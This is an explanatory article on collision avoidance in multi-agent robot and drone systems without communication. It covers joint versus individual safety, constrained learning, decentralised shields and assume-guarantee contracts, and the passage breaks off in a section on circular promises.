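# Joint and individual safety in multi-agent systems: avoiding collisions without communication or shared policies

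## What individual safety and joint safety mean

A multi-agent system is a group of robots, vehicles, aircraft or programs that act in one environment and each choose their own actions, such as drone teams, warehouse robots or cars at a crossing. The group can be in danger even when every member is in a state that would be safe if it were alone. The standard example is two drones at the same point in clear air. A single computer that steers all the drones can rule out such combinations directly. Much of the research on multi-agent safety deals with a harder situation, in which each agent decides for itself, exchanges no messages with the others and may not know how they decide.

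### Agents, policies and joint actions

An agent observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Its state is the information about it that matters for what happens next, which for a drone usually means position and velocity. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a mapping from states to a probability distribution over actions, which includes the special case of an agent that always takes the same action in the same state. An engineer may write the policy by hand, or it may come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, collects numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more.

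The states of all agents form the joint state, and their simultaneous actions form the joint action. Much of the difficulty in avoiding collisions arises because each agent chooses its action before seeing what the others have chosen. For example, two drones hovering on either side of an empty spot can both observe that it is empty, move into it, and crash. Better sensors would not have prevented the crash, but either drone could have moved in safely if the other had stayed put.

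### Two separate conditions

Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh (2020), in *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes*, split safety into two conditions. An agent's state s is individually safe if and only if r(s) ≥ h, where r(s) is a numerical rating of the state and h is a threshold. The joint state of N agents is the list (s¹, …, sᴺ), and U is the set of all jointly unsafe states. The group is safe at a given moment if every agent's state is individually safe and the joint state is not in U.

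In a simulation of rovers on a 100-square-metre patch of Mars, r follows the altitude of the ground, because a rover that drives too low may be impossible to recover. U contains every joint state in which two rovers are within 0.1 metres of each other.

Passing the individual test does not keep the rovers out of U because r depends on the state of only one agent, so its value for one rover stays the same wherever the other rovers are. Raising the common threshold prevents collisions only if it forbids every state. If any state s passes the test, two agents can both be in s, where each passes but they occupy the same place. In the rover simulation, the ratings also work against joint safety because r is the reward that the rovers collect, so high ground attracts all of them at once.

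*Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction but uses the terms local and global properties. Local properties, such as avoiding obstacles or staying within limits on speed, acceleration and torque, depend on only one agent's state. Avoiding collisions between agents is a global property, which depends on the joint state. It requires ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ > rₛ for every pair of agents i and j, where p is an agent's position and rₛ is the minimum distance.

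Joint safety can also mean staying close enough together. In a second experiment by Zhu and colleagues, two quadcopters start 1 unit apart and carry one item together. Here U contains the joint states in which they are more than 3 units apart, because they lose the item beyond that distance. A real pair would need both a minimum and a maximum distance.

Garg and colleagues list another requirement of this type: the group must stay connected, meaning that every agent can reach every other by radio, either directly or through intermediaries. Unlike collision avoidance, this requirement cannot be split into separate conditions on each pair of agents. In a chain of three robots, the outer two may be far out of each other's range as long as the middle one stays where it is. Whether an outer robot may drive off therefore depends on what both of the others do.

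Membership in U also doesn't show which agent should have acted differently. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three warehouse robots pushing one large payload past an obstacle. One robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing towards the goal. If the training procedure penalizes all three equally when the payload crashes, they receive conflicting corrections and get stuck. *SafeDiSTL* instead computes how strongly each robot's action influences the violation and divides the penalty accordingly. In the payload task, this gave 1.6 to 5.1 times the rate of safe successes that other constrained learning methods reached. The procedure needs a simulation that can trace the effect of each action, so it helps during training but doesn't determine how a robot should act around an unfamiliar agent.

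Being outside U now does not guarantee that an agent can stay outside it. A car ten metres from a wall, for example, may be moving too fast to stop in time. Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm avoids only immediate jointly unsafe states, although a collision can become unavoidable several steps before it happens.

### Two drones on nine cells

Suppose two drones, A and B, fly over a three-by-three grid. One cell is individually unsafe, perhaps because it contains a mast. The drones are jointly unsafe when they are in the same cell.

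The two drones can be placed in 9 × 9 = 81 ways. Eight of the cells have no mast, so 8 × 8 = 64 placements are individually safe. The drones share a cell in 8 of these, which leaves 56 placements that are both individually and jointly safe.

Suppose now that the engineers want to prevent collisions with individual constraints, so that each drone only needs to check its own cell. They must give A and B separate lists of permitted cells with no cell in common, since the drones could otherwise meet there. The number of allowed placements is the length of one list times the length of the other. Giving each drone four cells allows 4 × 4 = 16 placements, while a split of five and three allows 15, and seven and one allows only 7. Individual constraints therefore allow at most 16 of the 56 safe placements and forbid at least 40.

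The share of safe placements lost grows quickly with the number of drones. Three drones on the same grid have 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 safe placements, but dividing the grid into territories of three, three and two cells leaves only 18. With eight drones, each gets one cell and can never move. Even with two drones, A can never deliver to a cell in B's territory, however far away B is.

The advantage of territories is that drone A need not observe B, predict it or know anything about its policy, except that B stays in its own territory. To recover some of the 40 lost placements, the engineers have to let the cells open to A depend on where B is. A must then observe B, and simultaneous moves become a problem again. If A and B are on opposite sides of a free cell, each can safely enter it only if the other does not.

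A grid model can also miss collisions that happen between decisions. If two drones in neighbouring cells swap places, the joint state is outside U before and after the move, yet they meet halfway. Physical robots therefore need a check that covers the time between decisions. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, So and colleagues, 2026) provides one for teams of drones that carry a load on cables. The learned policy sets a new target position at each decision step, and a faster controller on board follows it with some error. The proof assumes a known upper bound on this error and tightens every safety constraint by that bound multiplied by the most that the constraint's value can change per unit of position error. If the tightened constraints hold for the target positions, the original ones are guaranteed to hold at every instant of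 the real flight, unless something such as a gust pushes the error past the bound.

### What agents have left when they exchange no messages

Without messages, agents can still observe one another, and they can bring along whatever they agreed on before the start.

How much agents observe varies between systems. Zhu and colleagues assume that every agent sees the states and actions of all others at every step. The agents also know U, the threshold h and the dynamics, meaning the effect of an action on a state, but not each other's policies. Some drone teams observe much less. *Decentralized Real-Time Planning for Multi-UAV Cooperative Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) describes an earlier control scheme in which drones carrying a shared load measure only their positions relative to one another. *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement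 Learning* (Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with a team in which no drone observes any other. Each drone knows its own state and identity number, the position and orientation of the load, and the target. When one drone pulls the load, the others react to the load's movement.

An agent can also infer another agent's constraints from its actions, as in *Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026) by Nguyen, Li and colleagues. Their agents run safety filters, which correct any action that would break a constraint. The observer works backwards from the corrected action, so it must know how such a filter works.

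Agents don't need to coordinate in every situation. In *Automatic Generation of Communication Requirements for Enforcing Multi-Agent Safety*, Kim, Arcak and colleagues (2018) compute the part of the joint state space in which agents may act independently, such as when drones are far apart. Methods for agents without communication are needed only in the rest of that space.

Garg and colleagues call a system decentralized if its agents do not communicate and distributed if they do, but they note that other researchers use the two words interchangeably. A method described as "decentralized" may therefore well depend on communication between agents.

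The agents' prior agreements matter at least as much as their observations, and each method in use assumes one of three levels of prior agreement.

At the highest level, all agents run the same method. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent a barrier function, which depends on the agent's own state and what it observes nearby. The function is non-negative when the agent is safe and may decrease only at a limited rate. If every agent starts safe and obeys this condition, no two agents come closer than the minimum distance. Qin and colleagues compare the condition to a contract. It includes the rate at which an agent's observations change, which depends on what its neighbours do, so a neighbour that doesn't follow the condition can cause the agents near it to violate it. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical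 Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that all enforce their pairwise constraints, provided that the two agents in each pair hold identical constraints about each other.

Training a team together also belongs at this level, because the coordination happens before flight. Zeng and colleagues' drones exchange no information in flight, but they all carry copies of one neural network, which was trained in a simulator where a second network received the complete joint state.

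At the next level down, agents with different programs share only a rule. At an unmarked crossing, two drivers who both know that the car from the right goes first don't need to know anything else about each other. In the nine-cell example, a rule giving drone A priority determines which drone may enter the contested cell, but not how B gets out of the way. The rule fails if one drone's program doesn't include it, or if each drone treats itself as having priority.

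At the lowest level, the agents share nothing about how to behave. In the rover experiment of Zhu and colleagues, 19 of the 20 rovers make no attempt to avoid unsafe states, and the remaining one has to predict their moves. They also give the example of rival robot football teams, which want to avoid damaging crashes but have no reason to share their policies with each other.

A method built for one level can still work when the real situation belongs to a lower one. In a test with three drones carrying a load, Zeng and colleagues replaced one drone's policy with a different controller and ordered that drone to move 0.7 metres outwards, to pull the load away from its target position, and then 0.3 metres inwards. The other two drones compensated, whereas a policy that had learned to rely on the states of all drones failed the same test. However, this result concerns the load's position, not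 collisions. Choi and colleagues point out that the approach assumes an environment without collisions and does not address safety explicitly.

### "Never" and "rarely on average"

A constraint on the joint state can mean two quite different things. A hard constraint must hold at every moment: the distance between any two drones is at least d, without exception. The alternative is a limit on expected cost. The designer assigns a cost c to bad events, such as 1 for a collision, and demands that

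E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Here sₜ and aₜ are the joint state and joint action at step t, E is the average over many runs, and d is now a budget. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later events less weight. With a budget of 0.01 and no discounting, a policy that causes one collision in a hundred flights is acceptable. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts about 13% as much as one at the start.

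Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses this second form, called a constrained Markov decision process. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that hard constraints are difficult to learn and that engineers often enforce them with a separate safety filter. The average form suits wear or energy use, but it suits torque limits badly because exceeding one even once can ruin a robot arm. It suits mid-air collisions badly for the same reason.

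In one intermediate version, Zheng and colleagues score each run by its worst violation, whenever it occurs, without discounting. They then average the scores over runs and compare the result with a limit, so the average can meet the limit even if a few runs are bad. Setting the limit to exactly zero removes this problem. Garg and colleagues show that if each step is scored by the amount by which it exceeds the constraint, a total of zero means that no violation ever happened. Choi and colleagues state their requirement directly as a hard constraint, an inequality that every drone must satisfy at every step, separate from the task objective.

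A learned policy does not necessarily obey a hard constraint, and training with only a penalty gives even less assurance of safety. Garg and colleagues report that navigation policies trained with collision penalties reached 100% safety in tests with few agents, but violations exceeded 3% with 8 agents in one study and 20 in another. Part of the reason may be that the number of pairs that can collide grows faster than the number of agents. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and 20 agents form 190.

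Neither individual nor joint safety requires agents to make progress toward their goals. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. A fleet of delivery drones parked at proper distances on the ground is safe, even though it delivers no parcels. Zhu and colleagues designed their simulation so that rovers cannot avoid collisions by staying where they are. The rovers have no option to stand still, and one that drives off the edge of the map reappears on the opposite side. When cautious agents block one another permanently, the failure is called deadlock.

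### Why one central controller is often ruled out

If one computer received all states and chose the joint action, U would be an ordinary constraint on a single decision-maker, and no agent's policy would be unknown. Zhu and colleagues reject this option mainly because the problem becomes too large as agents are added. A drone that can hover or move in four directions has 5 actions, so two drones have 25 joint actions and ten have 5¹⁰, almost ten million. On the nine-cell grid, ten drones would have about 3.5 billion joint positions.

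Good controllers do not search through all of these, but they still take longer to decide as the team grows. Zeng and colleagues ran a leading central controller for cable-suspended loads on a small onboard computer. It took 78 milliseconds per decision for three drones, 174 for five and 267 for six, so each added drone increased the time by roughly half. The controller had to make a decision every 100 milliseconds, so that computer was already too slow for five drones. Their decentralized policy took 6 milliseconds regardless of team size. It was moderately less accurate, with an average position error of 0.52 metres against 0.45 for the central controller, though the comparison somewhat favours the central controller.

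A central controller also needs fresh data from every agent and a reliable way to send commands back. Messages use energy and arrive late, which is why Zhu and colleagues imagine their rovers working without them. Some groups cannot have a central controller because their agents, such as cars from competing manufacturers or robots from rival teams, have different owners who would not let one another steer them.

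Removing the central planner does not make the planning problem easier. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the computation needed to find the best possible plan is polynomial in the size of the system when one planner sees the complete state, although that size grows very rapidly as agents join. When several agents each act on their own partial observations, the computation is essentially doubly exponential. Decentralized methods run fast because they settle for a workable plan instead of the best one. According to Qin and colleagues, central control hardly scales, and decentralized control without coordination often comes without guarantees.

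One approach is to train the agents together and then have them act independently. One study trained policies with 8 agents and ran them with up to 1,024, with low but nonzero collision rates. Choi and colleagues trained with three to five drones and flew up to six, while most real demonstrations in the field use two or three. This approach requires control of the whole team before it starts, so it doesn't work for cars, since nobody can train a car together with every other car it will meet.

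## Giving each agent a set of actions that is always safe

Fixed territories keep two drones apart without messages, but they rule out most of the safe placements. Shields can allow more of these placements. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces an agent's action when the action could lead to an unsafe state. For each situation, it has a permission set, the set of actions the agent may take. These sets change as the drones move, but each drone can still safely pick any action from its own set without knowing what the other will pick.

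A shield works with any policy, including one that an agent is still learning. Some shields let the agent choose only from the permitted actions. Others replace any unsafe action it proposes with a safe one, usually with a penalty so that the agent learns to propose safe actions. Both designs enforce the constraint from the first training step, when the agent still acts almost at random. Training with penalties alone cannot do this, because the agent has to collide before it receives a penalty.

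### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Since a collision can become unavoidable several steps before it happens, engineers compute the shield in advance, from a model of how joint actions change the joint state. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) describe this computation as a game between two players. All the agents together form one player, which chooses joint actions. The other is the environment, which determines everything the agents don't control, such as the wind. The agents win if they can stay out of U forever, whatever the environment does.

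A later paper, *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024), gives a simple procedure for solving the game:

1. Mark every state in U as lost.
2. In every other state, keep only the joint actions that cannot lead to a lost state.
3. If a state has no joint actions left, mark it as lost too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new state is lost.

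The procedure must end because the model has finitely many states. If the starting state is lost, no shield exists. Otherwise, the shield permits the joint actions that remain in each state.

Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at up to 3 cells per step. In each step it can lower its speed by 1, keep it or raise it by 1, and it then moves forward at the new speed. With 2 free cells ahead and a speed of 3, it can brake to 2 and reach the last free cell, but in the next step it can slow only to 1, so it hits the wall. The first round of the procedure marks "no free cells, speed 2" as lost, and the second round therefore marks "2 free cells, speed 3". With 3 free cells, the drone can brake to 2, then 1, then 0, and stop before the wall. The finished shield never lets the drone reach speed 3 with fewer than 3 free cells ahead.

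The model can be much simpler than the real environment. To prevent collisions, Melcer and colleagues model only the agents' relative positions and leave out walls and rewards. The model must include every outcome that can occur in the real environment, though it may also include some that never occur.

The computation covers all agents at once, and ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) report in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that it grows exponentially with the number of agents. They reduce it by using several smaller shields, each of which monitors only some of the agents. When an agent crosses a border between shields, one shield must allow it to leave and another must allow it to join. If either blocks the move, the agent takes a default action such as staying put. But each shield still checks a joint action, so its agents must communicate their intended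 actions to it before they move.

### Every combination must be safe

A shield for the whole group permits a set of joint actions, but agents that cannot communicate cannot use that set directly. Melcer and colleagues give the example of a rule that an even number of agents must take a certain action. Under this rule, an agent cannot check whether its own action is safe without the choices of all the others.

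The agents can do without messages if the permission sets satisfy one condition. Let S(x) be the set of safe joint actions in joint state x, and let P₁(x), …, Pₙ(x) be the permission sets of the n agents, none of them empty. The condition is

P₁(x) × … × Pₙ(x) ⊆ S(x).

The left side is the Cartesian product of the permission sets, which contains every joint action the agents can produce by each picking from its own set. All of these joint actions must be safe.

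*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example in which this condition has a drawback. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. The joint actions (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) are safe, but (1,1) is not. The agents could be two drones on either side of an empty cell, where 1 means entering the cell and 0 means staying put.

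Suppose each agent may take an action only if it is safe whatever the other does. Action 1 fails this test for both agents, because the other might also choose 1. Each permission set is then {0}, so the only joint action left is (0,0), and neither drone ever enters the cell.

The product condition is less strict. Agent 1's actions only have to be safe in combination with the actions in agent 2's permission set. If agent 1 has the set {0,1} and agent 2 has {0}, the possible joint actions are (0,0) and (1,0), which are both safe. Exchanging the sets gives (0,0) and (0,1). To allow all three safe joint actions, both sets would have to contain 1, which would make the unsafe (1,1) possible. The engineers therefore have to give up at least one safe joint action, and it may be the most useful one. Adalat and colleagues recover such losses with contracts, in which agents rely on each other's promises.

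The proportion of safe joint actions lost is smaller when each agent has more actions. If two drones have one empty cell between them and each can hover or move in four directions, 24 of the 25 joint actions are safe. If each drone is limited to actions that are safe whatever the other does, neither can enter the empty cell, and 4 × 4 = 16 joint actions remain. If only one drone has to stay out of the cell, 5 × 4 = 20 remain.

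The four additional joint actions depend on the assumption that the other drone obeys its permission set. A drone that enters the cell is safe only if this assumption holds, but one that stays out cannot collide in this step, whatever the other does.

Requiring each agent's actions to be safe whatever the others do can also leave an agent with no permitted action. Adalat and colleagues found that in three of their six test environments, no shield could meet this requirement for the safety rule they had chosen. One of these environments is a warehouse where an unloaded robot must not keep blocking a robot that carries a requested shelf. In some situations, the two robots have to make matching moves in the same step, and no move by the blocking robot is safe against every move by the other.

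The product condition avoids this problem as long as all agents can identify the current state. In any state where the group has at least one safe joint action, the engineers can select one and permit each agent only its own part of it. Melcer and colleagues call this the trivial solution. It is safe, but it leaves the agents nothing to decide or learn.

### Adding permitted actions one at a time

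The algorithm in the 2022 paper by Melcer and colleagues starts from the trivial solution and enlarges it. Its input is a central shield, which permits joint actions. For each state of this shield and each observation that can occur there, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Pick any joint action that the central shield permits, and put each agent's part of it into that agent's permission set.
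2. Take one further action of one agent, and combine it with all combinations of actions that the other agents' sets already contain.
3. Add the action to the agent's set if the central shield permits all the resulting joint actions and every agent can still work out the shield's next state. Otherwise, reject it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every remaining action of every agent.

In the example with two agents, suppose the algorithm picks (0,0) in step 1. It then tries adding action 1 to agent 1's set. The only new joint action is (1,0), which is safe, so agent 1's set becomes {0,1}. Next it tries adding action 1 to agent 2's set. This would allow (0,1) and (1,1), but (1,1) is unsafe, so the algorithm rejects the action and agent 2's set stays {0}.

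Agent 1 now has right of way. It may enter the cell or not, but agent 2 must stay out either way. If the algorithm had tried agent 2 first, agent 2 would have right of way instead. The starting joint action also matters, because agent 1 can never obtain action 1 if the algorithm starts from (0,1). According to Melcer and colleagues, the agent with priority still cannot force another into a state without safe actions, because the central shield excludes such states. Where agents don't compete for space, every action passes the test and the order makes no difference.

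The requirement about the shield's next state in step 3 is necessary because a shield may need memory. If agents have momentum, for instance, the permitted actions depend on how fast they are moving, which a single observation of their positions doesn't show. The shield therefore has internal states, and the next one may depend on the joint action. An agent that can't communicate knows only its own part of the joint action, so it has to work out the shield's next state from what it observes afterwards.

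Melcer and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with agents that each control a valve and can observe only the flow of water. If no water comes through another agent's valve, that valve may be closed, or open with no water flowing. If the two cases lead to different shield states, the agents can no longer tell which permission sets apply. The algorithm therefore records which shield state follows each possible observation. It rejects any action that would allow the same observation to lead to two different states, even if all the resulting joint actions are safe.

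Finally, the algorithm turns the permission sets into a separate shield for each agent. Melcer and colleagues prove that these individual shields together permit only joint actions that the central shield permits. They also prove that if the central shield satisfies the product condition and its next state is always identifiable, no other set of individual shields is more permissive. In other cases, the result is at least as permissive as the trivial solution but may not be the most permissive possible.

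### How much freedom the agents lose

Melcer and colleagues tested the algorithm on four grid maps of between 8 × 10 and 10 × 23 cells. Two agents had to swap places without colliding or passing through each other. Each agent could move in four directions or wait. It received 100 points when both had arrived and lost 1 point for every earlier step, or 10 if it hit a wall. Without a shield, the penalty for a collision was 30 points. The agents learned independently, each with a table of estimated values for its actions.

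Melcer and colleagues compared the central shield, the individual shields and no shield on every map, with both fixed and random starting positions. They trained each combination 10 times with different random seeds, for 2.5 million steps per run. The same shield worked for all four maps because its model contained only relative positions. Computing the central shield took about five minutes on a laptop, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds.

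Averaged over all shield states, the central shield permits 23.30 of the 25 joint actions and the individual shields permit 22.07, a loss of about 5%. The agents lose nothing when they are too far apart to collide, so the loss is larger when they are close together. With one empty cell between them, they lose at least 4 of 24 safe joint actions, or 17%.

Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions. Without a shield, trained agents with fixed starting positions averaged 12.3 violations per 100 episodes on one map and 4.8 on another, but none on the other two. The difference was much larger during training. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* (Tripakis and Amato, 2024) reports thousands of collisions for agents that trained without a shield and none for agents that trained with one.

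Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither type of shield consistently led to higher scores. This is fair for most maps, although agents with individual shields had the lower average in six of the eight comparisons. With random starting positions, they scored 80.3 against 88.4 on one map and 73.1 against 78.1 on another, and both gaps are more than twice the standard error. Giving up a few joint actions near other agents may lower scores on some maps.

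Another task tested whether the shields can prevent collisions that agents must act several steps ahead to avoid. Two particles move on an open grid, and each action changes a particle's previous movement instead of replacing it. The particles must not collide and must stay within 10 units of each other in each direction. The central shield permits 21.67 joint actions on average, and the individual shields permit 20.81.

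Unshielded agents committed about 3 violations per 100 episodes when they could observe relative positions and velocities. When they could observe only positions, they committed 34.3 with fixed starts and 115.7 with random starts. The shielded agents again committed none, because the shields tracked velocity using the change in position between steps.

In the version with positions only, the individual shields also led to higher scores than the central one: 82.8 against 70.9 with fixed starts and 80.5 against 70.8 with random starts. In the 2024 paper, Melcer and colleagues suggest that the central shield has so little advantage because it may permit an agent's action at one moment and block it at another due to something the agent cannot observe, which makes learning harder. An individual shield always permits the same actions for the same observation.

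### What the guarantee depends on

All of these experiments had only two agents. Even so, the central shield for the grid maps had 71,130 states before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicates and unreachable states, and the one for the particles had 170,348. The time needed to split a shield grows linearly with the number of combinations of state and observation, but that number tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents.

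The guarantee also holds only for the model of the environment. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their model with subtle but serious bugs before they had an accurate one. A model that leaves out a possible movement can produce a shield that permits a collision, and the proof would not reveal the mistake. They therefore warn against relying too heavily on a model that may not match the environment.

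The method makes an even stronger assumption about the other agents. Tripakis and Amato state that the agents are safe as long as all of them follow the shield. If one drone has no shield, the others may enter cells that it was supposed to leave free. The method therefore needs the highest of the three levels of prior agreement.

Agents can collide even if their shields come from the same algorithm. Suppose two manufacturers each apply it correctly to the example with (1,1), but one program tries agent 1 first and the other tries agent 2 first. The first manufacturer's drone gets the set {0,1} as agent 1, and the second manufacturer's drone gets {0,1} as agent 2. Each shield is correct as part of its own pair, but together they allow both drones to enter the cell, where they can collide. To prevent this, the shields must come from the same computation, or the algorithm must use a fixed rule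 for all its arbitrary choices. Adalat and colleagues use such a rule in their method, so the same input always produces the same shield.

### Agents that observe different things

The 2022 algorithm requires all agents to base their shields on the same observation. This is realistic for two robots that both measure the distance between them, but not for a group in which one robot can see around a corner and another cannot.

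Without this requirement, the problem becomes much harder. Melcer and colleagues cite earlier proofs that constructing controllers for several agents with different observations is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can always finish and correctly determine whether a solution exists. This is why they compute a central shield first and then split it. If no central shield exists, no set of individual shields exists, but suitable individual shields may still exist when splitting fails.

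Splitting is difficult because one observation can fit many joint states. A drone that sees nothing nearby knows that the other drone is distant, but not where it is. Its permission set for that observation can contain only actions that are permitted in all of these states, and there may be no such action.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Two agents each choose between actions a₀ and a₁. In state s₀ they must choose the same action, and in state s₁ they must choose different ones. Agent 1 can tell the states apart, but agent 2 cannot. If the engineers tell agent 1 always to take a₀, agent 2 would have to take a₀ in s₀ and a₁ in s₁, which it can't do without knowing which state it is in. If they instead tell agent 2 always to take a₀, agent 1 can take a₀ in s₀ and a₁ in s₁, and both states are safe. The two instructions look equally good when each state is considered separately.

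The engineers therefore have to choose permission sets for all states together, and the number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of states. The 2024 method first lists, for each state, all safe products of permission sets that would become unsafe if any action were added. It starts by permitting every action, then goes through the unsafe joint actions. Whenever a product contains one, the method replaces that product with smaller ones, each of which removes one agent's part of the unsafe action. For (1,1), this gives the two solutions found above, each giving a different agent right of way.

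A SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, then chooses the products. The formula requires one product for each state, removes the actions that the chosen products exclude, and requires every agent to have at least one action left for every observation. The worst cases take exponential time, but modern solvers handle many very large formulas quickly.

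Shields can also use a fixed number of past observations. For example, if a drone detected another drone one step ago, the other drone must still be close. For a fixed length of history, there are finitely many possible shields to search, but if none of them works, a longer history might still help.

Melcer and colleagues tested the method on grid maps where agents can see each other only up to 2 cells away. Unshielded agents averaged 113.4 violations per 100 episodes, while shielded agents had none. Agents more than 2 cells apart cannot collide in a single step, so every action is safe when the other agent is out of sight. The method therefore required no history here.

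In a harder version of the task, agents could see only adjacent cells and had to move at every step. Each agent carried a flashlight that revealed the other up to 5 cells away for one step and then had to recharge. Only the method with the SAT solver could find shields for this task. These shields again prevented all violations, but the agents' scores fell as recharging took longer. On a 6 × 6 grid with a recharge time of 3 steps, agents whose shields remembered one past observation scored 74.9. Unshielded agents scored 83.4 but had 7.2 violations per 100 episodes. With a recharge time of 6, the shielded agents scored 30.0 and the unshielded ones 83.5. Without any history, the shielded score was −23.8, because agents that rarely know where the other is have very few moves that are certain to be safe.

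*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also covers agents with incomplete observations. In its tests, some shielded policies reached their goals at a high rate without any collisions.

### Learning the permission sets without a model

If no model exists, agents can try to learn their shields from experience. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) trains a neural network for each agent to give every action a safety score between 0 and 1. The permission set contains every action that scores above 0.5. The network divides the scores by the highest one, so at least one action always scores 1 and the set is never empty.

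To enforce the product condition, they combine the scores into a joint score F for each joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) in state s:

F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) ).

Here Fᵢ is the score of agent i's own action, and D is another learned function. F is never lower than the lowest individual score. Training pushes F towards 0 for joint actions that caused a collision, which works only if at least one agent's action also receives a low score and drops out of its permission set.

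D is necessary for joint actions that are safe but lie outside the product. In the example with (1,1), suppose agent 1 has the set {0,1} and agent 2 has {0}. The joint action (0,1) is safe, so F should be high, but agent 2's score for action 1 has to stay low. A high D allows both. The agents don't need D during execution because each uses only its own scores.

Melcer and colleagues ran 10 trials in each of three settings, a grid map and two kitchens from a simulation of the game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare soup in a cramped space. In all three, the number of unsafe actions per episode eventually fell to zero. In the kitchens, agents with a learned shield earned nearly as much reward as unshielded agents, which kept colliding until late in training. Agents that instead received a large penalty for collisions failed to learn a useful policy.

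The safety guarantee is weaker than with a computed shield. Agents have to collide during training before the network can learn which actions to exclude, and the product condition holds only where the network correctly recognizes unsafe joint actions. The method also requires that every agent observe the complete state and that a safe joint action exist in every state. The second requirement excludes vehicles with momentum, which can reach states where no action prevents a collision.

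## Letting agents rely on each other's promises

Melcer and colleagues compute permission sets for all agents at once, and this computation becomes too large when there are many agents. Engineers can instead give each agent a promise to keep and check the agents one at a time, assuming in each check that certain other agents keep their promises. A contract is a set of promises, one per agent, that together imply joint safety.

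Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning and first used it to check programs that run side by side. They write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ to mean that component C guarantees G under assumption A. According to *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), this means that every system that contains C and satisfies A also satisfies G. If a system violates A, G may not hold.

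### A platoon of ten cars

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) applies this idea to shields. One of its examples is a platoon, a line of cars numbered from back to front. The front car accelerates and brakes at random, and a separate agent controls each of the others. Once per second, each agent chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². It observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap dᵢ between them. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so cars can reverse.

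Every gap must satisfy 0 < dᵢ < 200 metres. If a gap reaches 0, both cars are damaged, stop, and no longer respond to their agents.

If each car is responsible for the gap in front of it, a shield exists for car 1 at the back but not for car 2. Car 1 might hit car 2 from behind, and car 2 cannot prevent this. Car 2 would then stand still while car 3 drove more than 200 metres away or reversed into it. Brorholt and colleagues note that letting car 2 observe the gap behind it doesn't help.

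A shield for car 2 does exist if it may assume that car 1 never hits it, and car 1's own shield makes this assumption true. Car 3 can then rely on car 2, and so on up the line. The general rule is a chain:

⟨true⟩ C₁ ⟨G₁⟩, ⟨G₁⟩ C₂ ⟨G₂⟩, …, ⟨Gₙ₋₁⟩ Cₙ ⟨φ⟩ together imply ⟨true⟩ C₁ ‖ … ‖ Cₙ ⟨φ⟩.

Here φ is the safety requirement, "true" means that the component assumes nothing, and ‖ means that the components run together. In the version for shields, agent i may rely on the promises of all agents with lower numbers. To compute agent i's shield, the engineers remove from the model every action that would break one of those promises. They then solve the usual game against the environment, using only the variables that agent i observes.

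This saves a great deal of computation. Brorholt and colleagues had completed less than 3% of a central shield for just three cars when they stopped after 12 hours. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the individual shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200-metre maximum, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds. The controlled cars all have the same task, so one shield works for all nine in a platoon of ten.

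The shielded cars then learned to keep their gaps small, and they had no safety violations in the evaluation runs. Their lowest sum of all gaps over 100 seconds was 26,435, an average gap of about 29 metres. Cars that chose randomly among the permitted actions averaged about 80 metres. The best policy trained with penalties and no shield averaged about 19 metres, but it risked a crash.

The engineers have to find suitable promises themselves, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". In their second example, ten units of a chemical plant pass material to one another. No tank may overflow, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty. Unit 9 cannot guarantee on its own that it won't run empty, since its single external supplier may deliver less than the consumer takes. Every unit therefore promises not to run empty, although safety requires this only of units 9 and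 10. With these stricter promises, computing the shields took less than a second.

### Promises that depend on each other in a circle

The chain rule requires an order in which no agent relies on a later one. Without this restriction, agents can pass every check and still break their promises. Suppose drones A and B each promise to stay in their own half of a grid. An engineer verifies that A keeps its promise if B does, and that B keeps its promise if A does. If both drones leave their halves at the same moment, they still pass both checks, because a conditional statement is true whenever its condition is false.

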